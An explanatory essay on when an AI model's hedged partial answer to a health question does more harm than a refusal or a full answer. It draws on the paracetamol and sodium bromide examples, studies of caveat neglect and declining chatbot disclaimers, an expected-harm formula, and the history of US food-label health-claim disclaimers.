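# When a hedged partial answer is more dangerous than refusing or answering fully

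## What a hedged partial answer is and how it can be the worst choice

When someone asks an AI model a question that bears on their health or safety, the model can answer in full, refuse, or give a hedged partial answer, which includes caveats but leaves out something the reader needs to act safely. Developers and users often regard the hedged partial answer as a safe middle ground between saying too much and saying nothing. Questions about health and safety are now common. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year.

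An adult with toothache might ask a model how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is safe to take. A full answer could give the limits in *Paracetamol for adults*, a page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) last reviewed in March 2026: one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours between doses, no more than eight tablets in 24 hours, and no more than three days without a doctor's advice. It would also include a warning that cold and flu remedies may contain paracetamol, so taking both can lead to a dangerous excess, and advice to contact NHS 111, the service's advice line, after taking more than the packet allows. A refusal would state only that the model cannot give medical advice. A hedged partial answer would give the dose, the interval and the daily limit, then add that everyone is different and suggest consulting a doctor if in doubt.

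Every statement in that last reply is true, but a reader who also takes a cold remedy containing paracetamol can follow the reply exactly and still take too much. Paracetamol overdose is the leading cause of acute liver failure in the United States, and most cases are unintentional, according to a summary of *Risk of unintentional overdose with non-prescription acetaminophen products* (Wolf, King and Jacobson, 2012). More than 600 American medicines contain the drug, and *Testing of Candidate Icons to Identify Acetaminophen-Containing Medicines* says that an important root cause of accidental overdose is people's failure to recognise it as an ingredient.

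### Missing content and added caution

A hedge is any wording that limits how far the reader should rely on a statement. "Consult a doctor" is a general caveat, a hedge that fits any answer. "I am not a doctor" is a disclaimer, a general caveat about the source. "Do not combine this with a cold remedy that contains paracetamol" is a specific caveat, because it names the danger, when it arises, or what to do then. "Call 111 if you have taken more than the packet allows" is conditional advice, which changes with a stated trigger. Some hedges express doubt about whether a statement is true, and their usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

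A partial answer leaves out a warning, question or action that the reader needs in order to act safely. This is an error of omission, whereas an error of commission is stating or recommending something wrong or harmful. An answer can be partial or complete whether or not it is hedged.

An accurate answer can leave out content without showing any caution. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared answers from Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini with a reference set of facts about cancer medicines. Accuracy was consistently high, but the median answer contained only 61.1% of the relevant information for Copilot and 73.8% for Gemini. Both chatbots' answers were least complete but most accurate on the precautions a patient should take, so an evaluator who checked only for false statements would have rated those answers highest. In *IatroBench*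 (2026), a test of what medical answers leave out, 98 of the 329 model responses in which the evaluation found no hedging, refusal or other mechanism of omission still lacked at least one critical action.

An answer can also include caution without losing its content. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, sent 41 models the same 19 mental health cases, worded as if from a clinician, a family member or the patient, and collected 35,055 replies. Of the 541 replies that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for generalised anxiety, 539 warned of dependence, set a time limit or said that the drug was not a first choice. Replies to clinicians tended to include a dose and a duration with the caution, while replies to patients and relatives tended to give only the warning.

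How much an omission matters depends on what the reader could have done with the missing information. Leaving out the dose of a prescription sedative may do little harm, because a patient needs a prescriber to get the drug, and the prescriber will set the dose. Leaving out the name of a treatment can matter more, because a patient who never hears it cannot raise it at an appointment. Lisdexamfetamine, for example, is the only medicine with US approval for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked the models an open question about what to recommend, 92% of replies to clinicians recommended it, compared with 18% of replies to patients.

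### Silence read as an all-clear

The British philosopher Paul Grice explained why an omission can mislead even when every sentence is true. In his account, listeners assume that speakers are cooperative and follow certain maxims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more so. Listeners therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In one of Grice's examples, a driver mentions being low on petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the station is open, since a helpful person who knew it was shut would have said so.

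The person with toothache reasons the same way. A reply that lists the dose, the gap between doses and the daily limit looks like a list of all the limits that matter, so the reader concludes that there are no others to worry about. The more complete the list looks, the more confident the reader becomes. Only a partial answer creates this false reassurance, because a refusal contains no list and a full answer leaves out nothing important.

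Grice also recognised that the maxims can conflict. A speaker may lack the evidence to say as much as the listener wants, and must then choose between saying too little and saying something unsupported. An honest speaker can reduce the conflict by saying what the answer leaves out, for example, "I don't know what other medicines you are taking, and some contain the same drug." If the speaker says only "Everyone is different", the listener doesn't learn what is missing and will infer just as much from the speaker's silence.

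When the answer comes from a machine, automation bias can add to the effect. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking, which includes taking the machine's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Psychologists have studied it in experiments with alarms and decision aids. An omission also gives the reader nothing to check, unlike an invented fact, which can contradict something the reader knows. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of AI replies on mental health, calls omission a silent failure for this reason and found that omissions, at 13.2%, were more common than invented content.

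### A search that ends too early

Someone who gets half an answer may feel no need to read the packet or ring a pharmacist, as they might have done after getting no answer. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. One group read arguments on both sides. The rest read about half as much, with arguments on one side only, but rated their information as just as adequate. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a 100-point scale against 65. Reading only one side moved the share favouring a merger by about 33 percentage points in one direction or 32 in the other, depending on the side. When some of these participants then read the missing arguments, their confidence fell slightly, to 67, and about two-thirds kept their first recommendation.

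That experiment involved no AI and no personal stakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes closer to the case of a chatbot. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI would nearly always get wrong, so following its advice could not count as sensible delegation. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. A ten-cent penalty for each wrong answer made people somewhat more careful, but those with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

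The advice in these experiments was complete but wrong, whereas a hedged partial answer is incomplete but mostly right, so the effect may differ in size. The mechanism probably still applies, because any answer makes people more inclined to consider a question settled. The omission does harm only if readers stop looking before they find the missing part, and they may stop sooner when the answer looks well founded. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in an experiment that participants were less likely to ask a follow-up question when a reply included sources or explanations.

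### Caveats that readers discount

The usual defence of a hedged partial answer, that the caveat covers whatever the content leaves out, holds only if the reader acts on the caveat. Several kinds of evidence suggest that caveat neglect, which is acting on an answer as if its caveats were absent, is common.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a person replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the person asked for support or disputed the answer; in the rest, the person carried on. Expressions of uncertainty barely changed this. When an answer contained them, the probability of a request for support, relative to acceptance, was 1.10 times as high, and the probability of a dispute, relative to acceptance, was 1.04 times as high. These are associations in shared and volunteered conversations, and the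 transcripts don't show whether a person checked the answer elsewhere. But if hedged wording regularly made people stop and question an answer, a sample this large should show more than a 10% difference.

General caveats are also weak because they appear almost everywhere. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, 95% of replies to patients and family members recommended consulting a professional. (An automated judge made that count, and human coders who checked a sample found such advice somewhat less often.) Advice that appears in nearly every reply cannot help readers tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, so it is reasonable for them to learn to skip it. Disclaimers may be no more effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, discusses a randomised experiment with 400 participants that tested a standing disclaimer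 alongside two other interventions, and concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

Some readers heed a general caveat but still miss the danger because they lack the knowledge to apply it. Dho-Nagy, Bán and Brassai (2026), in *Self-Medication Safety Behaviours and Recognition of Pharmacological Risks*, analysed a survey of 206 Romanian adults without healthcare training. Of the 143 who said they regularly checked whether their medicines shared an active ingredient, 15.4% failed to recognise the risk in taking two products that both contained paracetamol, compared with 34.9% of the others. Those who checked recognised the risk more often, but a sentence naming the cold remedy might have helped those who still missed it. The same paper cites an earlier study of 500 adults in which 45.6% showed a potential overdose from combining two such products within a day.

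Some evaluators have started to count an answer as unsafe if it supports an unsafe belief, even when it includes safe caveats. Joy and Farhan (2026) used this rule in *MedPRESS*, for which they built 600 five-turn conversations where a simulated patient presses a model to endorse an unsafe medical belief. They counted noncommittal replies as neither safe nor unsafe. In the turn when the simulated patient cited friends and family, unsafe agreement across the 20 models fell from 58.5% to 39.0%, but noncommittal replies rose to 46.3%. They therefore concluded that the models had become vaguer and had not returned to the safe advice.

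### When refusing or answering fully does more harm

Refusing avoids false reassurance, but it isn't necessarily safe, because its value depends on where the person goes next. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was the cost of seeing a provider, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. The second figure was 38% among users under 30. Telling these people to ask their doctor does little to help them. Others don't reliably follow up either. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% said they later saw a doctor or other provider, though many of the rest may not have needed one.

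People who meet a refusal may also turn to a source that answers more readily but less well. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 participants rate correct answers, fabricated answers and refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Fabricated answers fell in between, even though they recognised them as less accurate. They did not take refusals as a sign of a careful system either, since they rated the other answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. The study measured satisfaction, not what people do after a refusal, but their preference for a doubtful answer over none is a reason to expect some of them to keep asking until they get one.

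Full answers can contain false statements, and the film experiments show how readily people adopt a fluent wrong answer. They can also be right in general but wrong for the reader. The eight-tablet limit is sound for most adults, but the NHS notes that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose and that paracetamol may not suit people who have liver or kidney disease or drink heavily. If the reader hasn't mentioned their weight or liver health, the model should ask or say what would change the answer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four models on 50 medical conversations after deleting half of the user's final message. The best model gave a confident, definite reply without flagging the gap in 6% of cases and the worst did so in 28%, though the rates varied with the AI system used to judge the replies.

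### Comparing expected harm

A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Let p be the chance that the person asking is in real danger, and a the chance that an endangered person acts safely after reading the reply. L is the loss if they do not. Let b be the chance that a person in no danger takes needless action, such as an unnecessary trip to a clinic, and C its cost. Then:

Expected harm = p(1 − a)L + (1 − p)bC

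The first term is the harm to people in danger whom the reply fails to protect, and the second is the harm from alarming everyone else. Suppose one asker in twenty is in danger (p = 0.05) and failing to protect that person does a hundred times as much harm as prompting needless action (L = 100, C = 1). The values of a and b below are illustrative.

| Reply | a | b | Harm from danger missed | Cost of needless action | Expected harm |
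|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.60 |
| Hedge with a clear trigger | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.095 | 0.85 |
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.285 | 2.29 |
| Vague hedge | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.095 | 3.10 |
| Refusal, with nowhere else to turn | 0.20 | 0.30 | 4.00 | 0.285 | 4.29 |

The vague hedge does worse than an ordinary refusal here because fewer endangered people end up acting safely. Its readers believe they have their answer, while many people who are refused ask someone else. A hedge with a clear trigger does almost as well as the full answer because it tells the endangered reader when to act, although it too may leave things out. The last row shows the same refusal with a lowered to 0.2, as it might be for someone who has no doctor or pharmacist and can't afford either. Refusal then becomes the worst choice, as it does whenever its a is below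 about 0.44.

The ranking also depends on how rare the danger is. With the original values of a and b, the vague hedge is worse than refusal only while p is above roughly 1%. Below that, the needless visits that a refusal causes outweigh the dangers it helps people to avoid. In general, a vague hedge does more harm than refusal when

pL × (a for refusal − a for the hedge) > (1 − p)C × (b for refusal − b for the hedge).

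High stakes therefore count against the vague hedge, as long as refusal sends people somewhere better. In emergencies, the error to watch is under-triage (advising less urgent care than the condition requires), because it lowers *a* in the cases where *L* is largest.

The values of a and b have to come from evidence, and the figures quoted so far do not measure them. KFF's 58% covers everyone who consulted AI about physical health, whether or not they were in danger. The 28.7% in Biswas and Lin's data counts follow-up questions to a chatbot, not safe actions. To estimate a, a researcher would have to follow people who face a known danger, give them different replies and record what they do. The formula also assumes the danger is already present, although a wrong full answer can create one, and it does not count benefits such as the relief of a toothache.

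### Harm to the asker and harm to others

The formula counts harm to the person asking, but leaving something out can serve a purpose when that person might harm someone else. Someone who asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed most likely wants to avoid an accident, though a few people might want to hurt someone. A person trying to stay safe needs to know which products to keep apart and what to do if they smell fumes, while an attacker would want quantities and methods. A reply that gives the safety information and withholds the quantities and methods leaves out nothing the first person needs, so it is not partial in the sense used here. OpenAI's safe-completion training also relies on splitting up an answer instead of refusing it entirely. It rewards the most helpful answer the company's safety policy allows, including a partial one.

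Leaving the warning about cold remedies out of the toothache answer protects nobody. A developer who trims medical answers for the reasons that apply to dangerous chemistry risks harming the user without making anyone else safer. The choice is harder when the same fact could be used to protect someone or to harm them. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets wants to know how many are dangerous, and so might a poisoner. Withholding the number could then reduce harm to others while raising it for the family, so the comparison must also count the harm to others that the omission prevents. A specific caveat can ease the conflict, since "call the poison line now, whatever the amount" protects the child without giving the number.

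## Sodium bromide for table salt, and the decline of the chatbot disclaimer

In August 2025 *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published the case of a man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide and developed bromism, or bromide poisoning. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) explain that many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety once contained bromide, and that bromism may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. The US Food and Drug Administration ended bromide's use between 1975 and 1989, but people can still buy it online.

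### The case and its missing chat log

The man was 60 and had no psychiatric or medical history. He had read about the harm that table salt (sodium chloride) can do, and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. He read on ChatGPT that bromide can substitute for chloride, and for three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide he had bought online.

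He then went to an emergency department and told the staff that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he did not mention taking anything. A blood test gave a falsely high chloride reading, well above normal, because the usual laboratory method also responds to large amounts of bromide. His bromide level turned out to be 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range. Within a day of arriving he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He recovered over three weeks with intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic, and was still well without medication two weeks after going home.

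The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. Judging by the dates, they thought he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, so they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they presumed a medical professional would have asked.

That reply is a hedged partial answer. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, but the reply failed to say that the swap is dangerous in food. Its caveat, "context matters," was too general to make that clear.

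The man's measured bromide level confirms the poisoning, and the doctors' test shows that a widely used model could produce such a reply, but without his chat log, nobody knows what he read. The case report's suggestion that the swap was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning, is therefore an inference. He may have asked a bare chemistry question or described his whole plan, and the reply he got may have had no caveat or a clear warning that he ignored. The case therefore cannot show that a general caveat failed.

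The case report also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the man's decision. He seems to have wanted to give up chloride before he asked, he was already on an extremely restrictive diet, and he might have come across bromide elsewhere. A single case also can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs, because nobody has counted the people who asked the same question and were not harmed. The doctors' test of ChatGPT 3.5 is limited too, because replies vary between attempts and that version dates from 2022.

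### Four replies to the man's question

Suppose he asked, "What can I use instead of chloride?" The four replies below are invented examples.

| Kind of reply | Wording | What it would have let him do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with replacing chloride." | Give up, rephrase the question or look elsewhere. He would have had no new substance to try, but no reason to drop his plan either. |
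| General caveat | "Bromide can often take the place of chloride, but context matters." | Buy sodium bromide and eat it, since nothing in the reply rules out food. |
| Specific caveat | "Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical processes, but don't eat it. It builds up in the body and can cause confusion and hallucinations." | Rule out bromide, or recognise the symptoms if he had already started. He might still have looked for another way to avoid chloride. |
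| Full answer with a question back | "If this is for food, don't replace chloride. Your body needs it, and advice to eat less salt is mainly about sodium. Never eat sodium bromide, which is poisonous. If you have been eating it, stop and call a poison centre today. Why do you want to avoid chloride?" | Drop the plan, get help if he had already started, and explain his diet, which might have brought its other problems to light. |

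Refusing looks safer here than answering with a general caveat, because a refusal doesn't name a poison. But a model would have to classify the question as risky before refusing it, and a question about replacing chloride could easily come from a chemistry student. If the man had mentioned his diet, the model would have had a reason to refuse and also enough information to warn him.

The specific caveat works without that knowledge. It protects someone who plans to eat the substance and gives the chemistry student only one extra sentence to read. Asking a question back can uncover the mistaken belief behind the plan, which a warning about bromide alone would not correct. But some people won't answer, so the same message has to include the warning.

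OpenAI responded publicly with more general cautions. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition and that users should not treat their output as a sole source. This disclaimer is outside the chat, and a man who thinks he is improving his diet may not believe that it applies to him. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a later article on the case, adds that OpenAI said it was working to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. That prompt might have led him to a doctor, but he would not have learned from it that bromide was dangerous.

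### What the audits counted

Disclaimers inside the chat have become much rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models on 500 medical questions drawn from common web searches, asking each question three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

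The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They excluded sentences such as "I suggest you consult your physician". An answer that only referred the reader to a doctor therefore counted as having no disclaimer, and the figures do not show whether such referrals also became rarer.

The 2022 figure is also less reliable than the 2025 figure because it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The years are the models' release years, and the researchers tested all the models in the spring of 2025. Each yearly average depends heavily on which models it covers. Among those from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. None of the four models from 2025 exceeded 2.1%.

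Even GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers mostly in answers about mental health. They appeared in 80.7% of those answers, 13.7% of answers on emergencies and only 0.3% of answers on medication safety and drug interactions. The last category is probably the closest to the man's question, and GPT-3.5 is the version his doctors tested, so a disclaimer on his answer would have been unusual even before the decline.

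Sharma and colleagues also tested models that interpret medical images, and report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and to just over a quarter of those about mammograms and skin images. The simple average of the four models' rates is about 10%.

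Referrals to a professional, by contrast, are nearly universal. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 replies from four models to 227 real queries that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. A doctor and a psychologist sorted the queries by urgency, and GPT-4o placed each reply on a five-step scale:

1. no disclaimer or referral
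2. a general disclaimer
3. advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse
4. advice to see a doctor
5. advice to get help urgently

About 97% of replies advised consulting a professional, and more urgent queries received stronger advice. Of the 160 replies to high-urgency queries, only four fell below step 4. But three of the four models also gave a plain "see a doctor" in most low-urgency cases, where the raters thought online advice was enough at first. Conditional advice, at step 3, was much less common. DeepSeek-V3 gave it most often, in 19% of its replies, nearly twice the share of any other model.

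The scale records only the highest step that a reply reaches, so a disclaimer followed by a referral counts as a referral. The study did not check whether the medical advice was correct, and for some models, GPT-4o agreed only moderately with the doctors who rated a sample of replies.

Flathers and colleagues counted referrals and disclaimers separately in their audit of mental health advice. Of all 35,055 replies, 85% advised consulting a professional and 11% included a disclaimer of competence. Human coders found referrals in 74% of the sample they checked. They often disagreed about what counted as a referral, but agreed more closely on disclaimers.

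The 11% does not mean that disclaimers came back after 2025. The questions were all about mental health, where Sharma and colleagues had found disclaimers common in earlier models, and the 11% is an average of very different rates. Of the 41 models, 21 included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91% and produced about a fifth of all the disclaimers in the audit. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across developers or generations. The wording of the question had a more consistent effect, with disclaimers in 14% of replies to patients and relatives and 6% of replies to clinicians.

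Together, the audits suggest that most recent models have stopped describing their own limits but still send people to a doctor. None tracked referrals over several years, so they don't show whether referrals have become more common as disclaimers disappeared.

### Whether the decline is a loss

Sharma and colleagues think it is. They fear that readers will mistake fluent, authoritative answers for advice that a clinician has approved, which would be most dangerous in emergencies. In their image tests, the models that diagnosed more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. The researchers don't accept greater accuracy as a reason to drop disclaimers, because even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional advice. They want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question.

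Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users. He was speculating from outside the companies, and his explanation, like the researchers' worry, depends on the assumption that disclaimers make people more cautious.

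The best support for that assumption comes from a small experiment with simulated voice assistants. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 adults read out questions about medicines and hear advice that clinicians had judged harmful. One question came from a person with a headache who was taking a blood thinner, and the assistant listed aspirin and similar painkillers. Half of the replies ended with a spoken disclaimer that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without it.

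This large difference shows how a general disclaimer can work. Listeners don't need to know about the interaction with blood thinners if the disclaimer leads them to a pharmacist who does. But in 45 of the 64 cases, people who heard the disclaimer chose to do something else. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do when they first heard the warning. In interviews, some found it obvious or thought it was there for legal protection, and participants said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. Others thought it made the assistant seem more professional.

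People's actual choices changed less consistently in a larger trial. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, apparently the 400-person experiment mentioned earlier, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) randomly assigned people to see AI advice either unchanged or with one of three changes, including a fixed reminder to verify the information. Participants answered a question, saw advice that might be right or wrong, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people who saw the reminder were better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the reminder made them give the advice less weight but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. It did not significantly improve the final answers in either task.

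The researchers avoided questions that required specialist knowledge, so that an ordinary person could work out the answer. That may be why a reminder to verify helped with the logic questions. Someone who knows nothing about bromide cannot work out that it is poisonous just by thinking harder. Each participant also saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer over time.

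In a medical survey, the content of the advice seemed to matter more than the disclaimer. For *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about common symptoms. In one, the chatbot told a user with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. 88.7% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, but 76.5% also judged the advice inaccurate. When an accurate reply about a rash carried a disclaimer, 50.4% wanted a second opinion, compared with about 88% for an inaccurate reply about a rash without one.

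These comparisons are only suggestive, because everyone saw the replies in the same order, the wording of the disclaimers varied, and the researchers did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer. But the results fit the simple explanation that people look for a second opinion when advice seems wrong to them. An answer with a missing warning may not seem wrong. Reis calls the evidence on disclaimers inconclusive, contrasting the results of Bickmore and colleagues with three experiments on AI-written science texts in *Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025). Reis takes those experiments to suggest that disclaimers alone may do little.

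The often-repeated idea that disclaimers backfire has much weaker support. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts on finance, medicine and AI that had a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or no disclaimer. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. But they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, against 3.23 to 3.40 with one, so the question cannot have measured what it was meant to. The sample was also mostly male and highly educated, and a survey this small could easily miss a real effect. The claim that disclaimers make AI seem honest, and therefore more trustworthy, rests on comments from some participants.

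On this evidence, the decline of the disclaimer is probably a modest loss. A disclaimer can prompt some people to consult a professional, at least when it is new to them, but most current answers already recommend that directly. For questions about medicines, disclaimers were already rare. Restoring them everywhere, as Sharma and colleagues propose, would add another general caveat to answers that already have one. They also want the wording to reflect the seriousness of the question, which is more promising because it moves towards a specific caveat. Neither Bickmore and colleagues nor Bo and colleagues compared a general disclaimer with a sentence naming the danger, the comparison that matters most for a case like the bromide poisoning.

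Another option is to teach people before they ask. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* describes a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some saw a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Average intention to use it for higher-risk questions was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in a control group. The trial measured intentions rather than behaviour. The lesson also helps only people who recognise that their question is risky, and a man looking for a substitute for chloride might not have thought he was asking a health question.

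## Disclaimers on American food labels and warnings in drug advertisements

When the evidence for a health claim is weak, American regulators can ban the claim from food labels or allow it with a disclaimer. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that they must consider a disclaimer before banning a claim. Government agencies and academics have since tested the wording of these disclaimers on thousands of consumers.

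### Why the court preferred disclaimers to a ban

A company must ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before claiming on a label that a food or supplement reduces the risk of a disease. Under rules that followed a 1990 law, the FDA authorised such a claim only if it found "significant scientific agreement" among experts that the evidence supported it. Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, who marketed supplements, asked the FDA to authorise four claims. Three were that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of some cancers, fibre the risk of colorectal cancer, and omega-3 fatty acids the risk of heart disease. The fourth was that 0.8 mg of folic acid in a supplement prevents neural tube defects, a type of birth defect, better than a smaller amount in food.

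The FDA rejected all four because the evidence was inconclusive, and it declined to consider allowing them with a disclaimer. (In American food law, a "disclaimer" is any qualifying statement added to a claim, including one about the evidence.) Pearson and Shaw sued, arguing that this violated their right to free speech, and won on appeal in *Pearson v. Shalala* (D.C. Circuit, 1999).

The government first argued that weakly supported health claims influence shoppers so strongly that they are bound to mislead. The judges called this "almost frivolous" because it treated consumers as if they were shopping under hypnosis. They took more seriously the argument that shoppers cannot check a health claim and may assume the government has approved it, which made the claims potentially misleading. A government can restrict potentially misleading commercial speech only if it has a substantial interest,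 the restriction directly advances that interest, and the fit between the restriction and the interest is reasonable.

The FDA defended the ban on the grounds of public health and fraud prevention. Nobody had alleged that the supplements were dangerous, so the judges reasoned that a ban could improve health only by steering people's limited money and attention towards better products. They considered this too indirect. They accepted that a ban prevents fraud, because a claim that never appears cannot confuse anyone. But they ruled that the ban did not fit that goal closely enough, because the FDA had not shown that a disclaimer, which restricts less speech, would fail to prevent the confusion. They relied on a 1977 case about lawyers' advertisements, in which the Supreme Court had rejected the idea that the public is better kept ignorant than "trusted with correct but incomplete information".

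They also suggested wording for disclaimers. A label for antioxidants could explain that researchers had studied foods containing the vitamins, so something else in those foods might have produced the effect. If shoppers might assume the government had approved a claim, the label could state that the FDA does not approve it. If a claim was true but left out a product's adverse effects, a prominent statement could list them.

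The FDA objected that consumers would be confused by many claims of varying reliability, but offered no evidence. The judges held that the government had to justify its restriction. They doubted that the government could show this confusion, but did not rule it out. They also allowed that the FDA might still ban a claim if the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it.

This is a strong argument for hedging over refusal. Suppressing inconclusive information makes the decision for every reader, including those who would have weighed it sensibly, and anyone who wants to withhold it should have to show that a caveat would not work. But the argument depends on the product being harmless and the reader understanding the disclaimer. The judges treated drugs as a separate category because they can do more harm.

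A health claim can do harm even when the product is harmless. Losh (2013), in *Health Claims Regulation*, imagines a consumer who relies on a supplement's claim that it reduces the risk of Alzheimer's disease and doesn't go to the doctor.

### Four levels of wording

Later rulings made it even harder for the FDA to refuse a claim. In 2002 a federal judge suggested that the FDA could ban a claim completely only if there was almost no good evidence for it and tests showed that a disclaimer would still leave the public deceived. The FDA responded with "qualified health claims", which have some credible support but fall short of significant scientific agreement. It agrees not to take action against companies that use the wording it has set for these claims, but it does not approve them.

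The FDA ranked claims at four levels. The examples below come from *Assessing Consumer Perceptions of Health Claims* (2006), a comment to the FDA by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising.

| Level | FDA's confidence in the science | Example of a claim | Wording about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis | None |
| B | Moderate or good | Omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease | "promising but not conclusive" |
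| C | Low | Selenium may reduce the risk of cancer | "limited and inconclusive" |
| D | Extremely low | Lycopene may reduce the risk of some cancers | "very limited and preliminary" |

Companies had to fit these disclaimers on their labels. The president of the olive oil company Pompeian complained to Packaging World that he could not simply print "heart healthy" but had to add "a whole paragraph of disclaimer", in a type size that depended on the type size of the claim.

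### What consumers understood

The International Food Information Council Foundation surveyed 5,642 consumers online. When asked to rank one claim from each level by scientific certainty, only 22% got the order right. Random guessing would get it right about 4% of the time, so the wording conveyed some information. But a third of participants thought the D claim, which had the weakest support, was the most certain.

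Shoppers rarely see four such claims together, so the foundation also asked separate groups to rate the certainty of single claims from 1 to 7. The FDA did the same with 1,920 consumers. Neither study found a significant relationship between the ratings and the levels of certainty the wording was meant to convey.

Part of the problem was the A claim, whose versions received average ratings of only 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7 in the FDA's test. Removing the word "may" made very little difference. The A claim does not mention evidence, and a shopper has no reason to know that the missing disclaimer means the support is strong.

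The FTC staff thought better wording could solve this, because their own tests of advertisements for an invented antioxidant supplement had worked better. One version stated that scientists had proved the supplement reduced the risk of cancer, and 58% of people who saw it thought scientists were "sure". This fell to 22% when the advertisement described the evidence as promising but unfinished, to 10% when it added that some studies had failed to show a benefit, and to 5% when a boxed disclaimer stated that most studies had failed to show one. The staff acknowledged that the first version very likely overstated the science, which made the contrast with the others easier to see.

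For real labels, they suggested describing the evidence at every level, from "very strong evidence shows" at the top to "limited evidence suggests" at the bottom, with a closing remark that the evidence is very weak. They had not tested this wording. They also suggested trying graphics such as stars, checkmarks or a thermometer.

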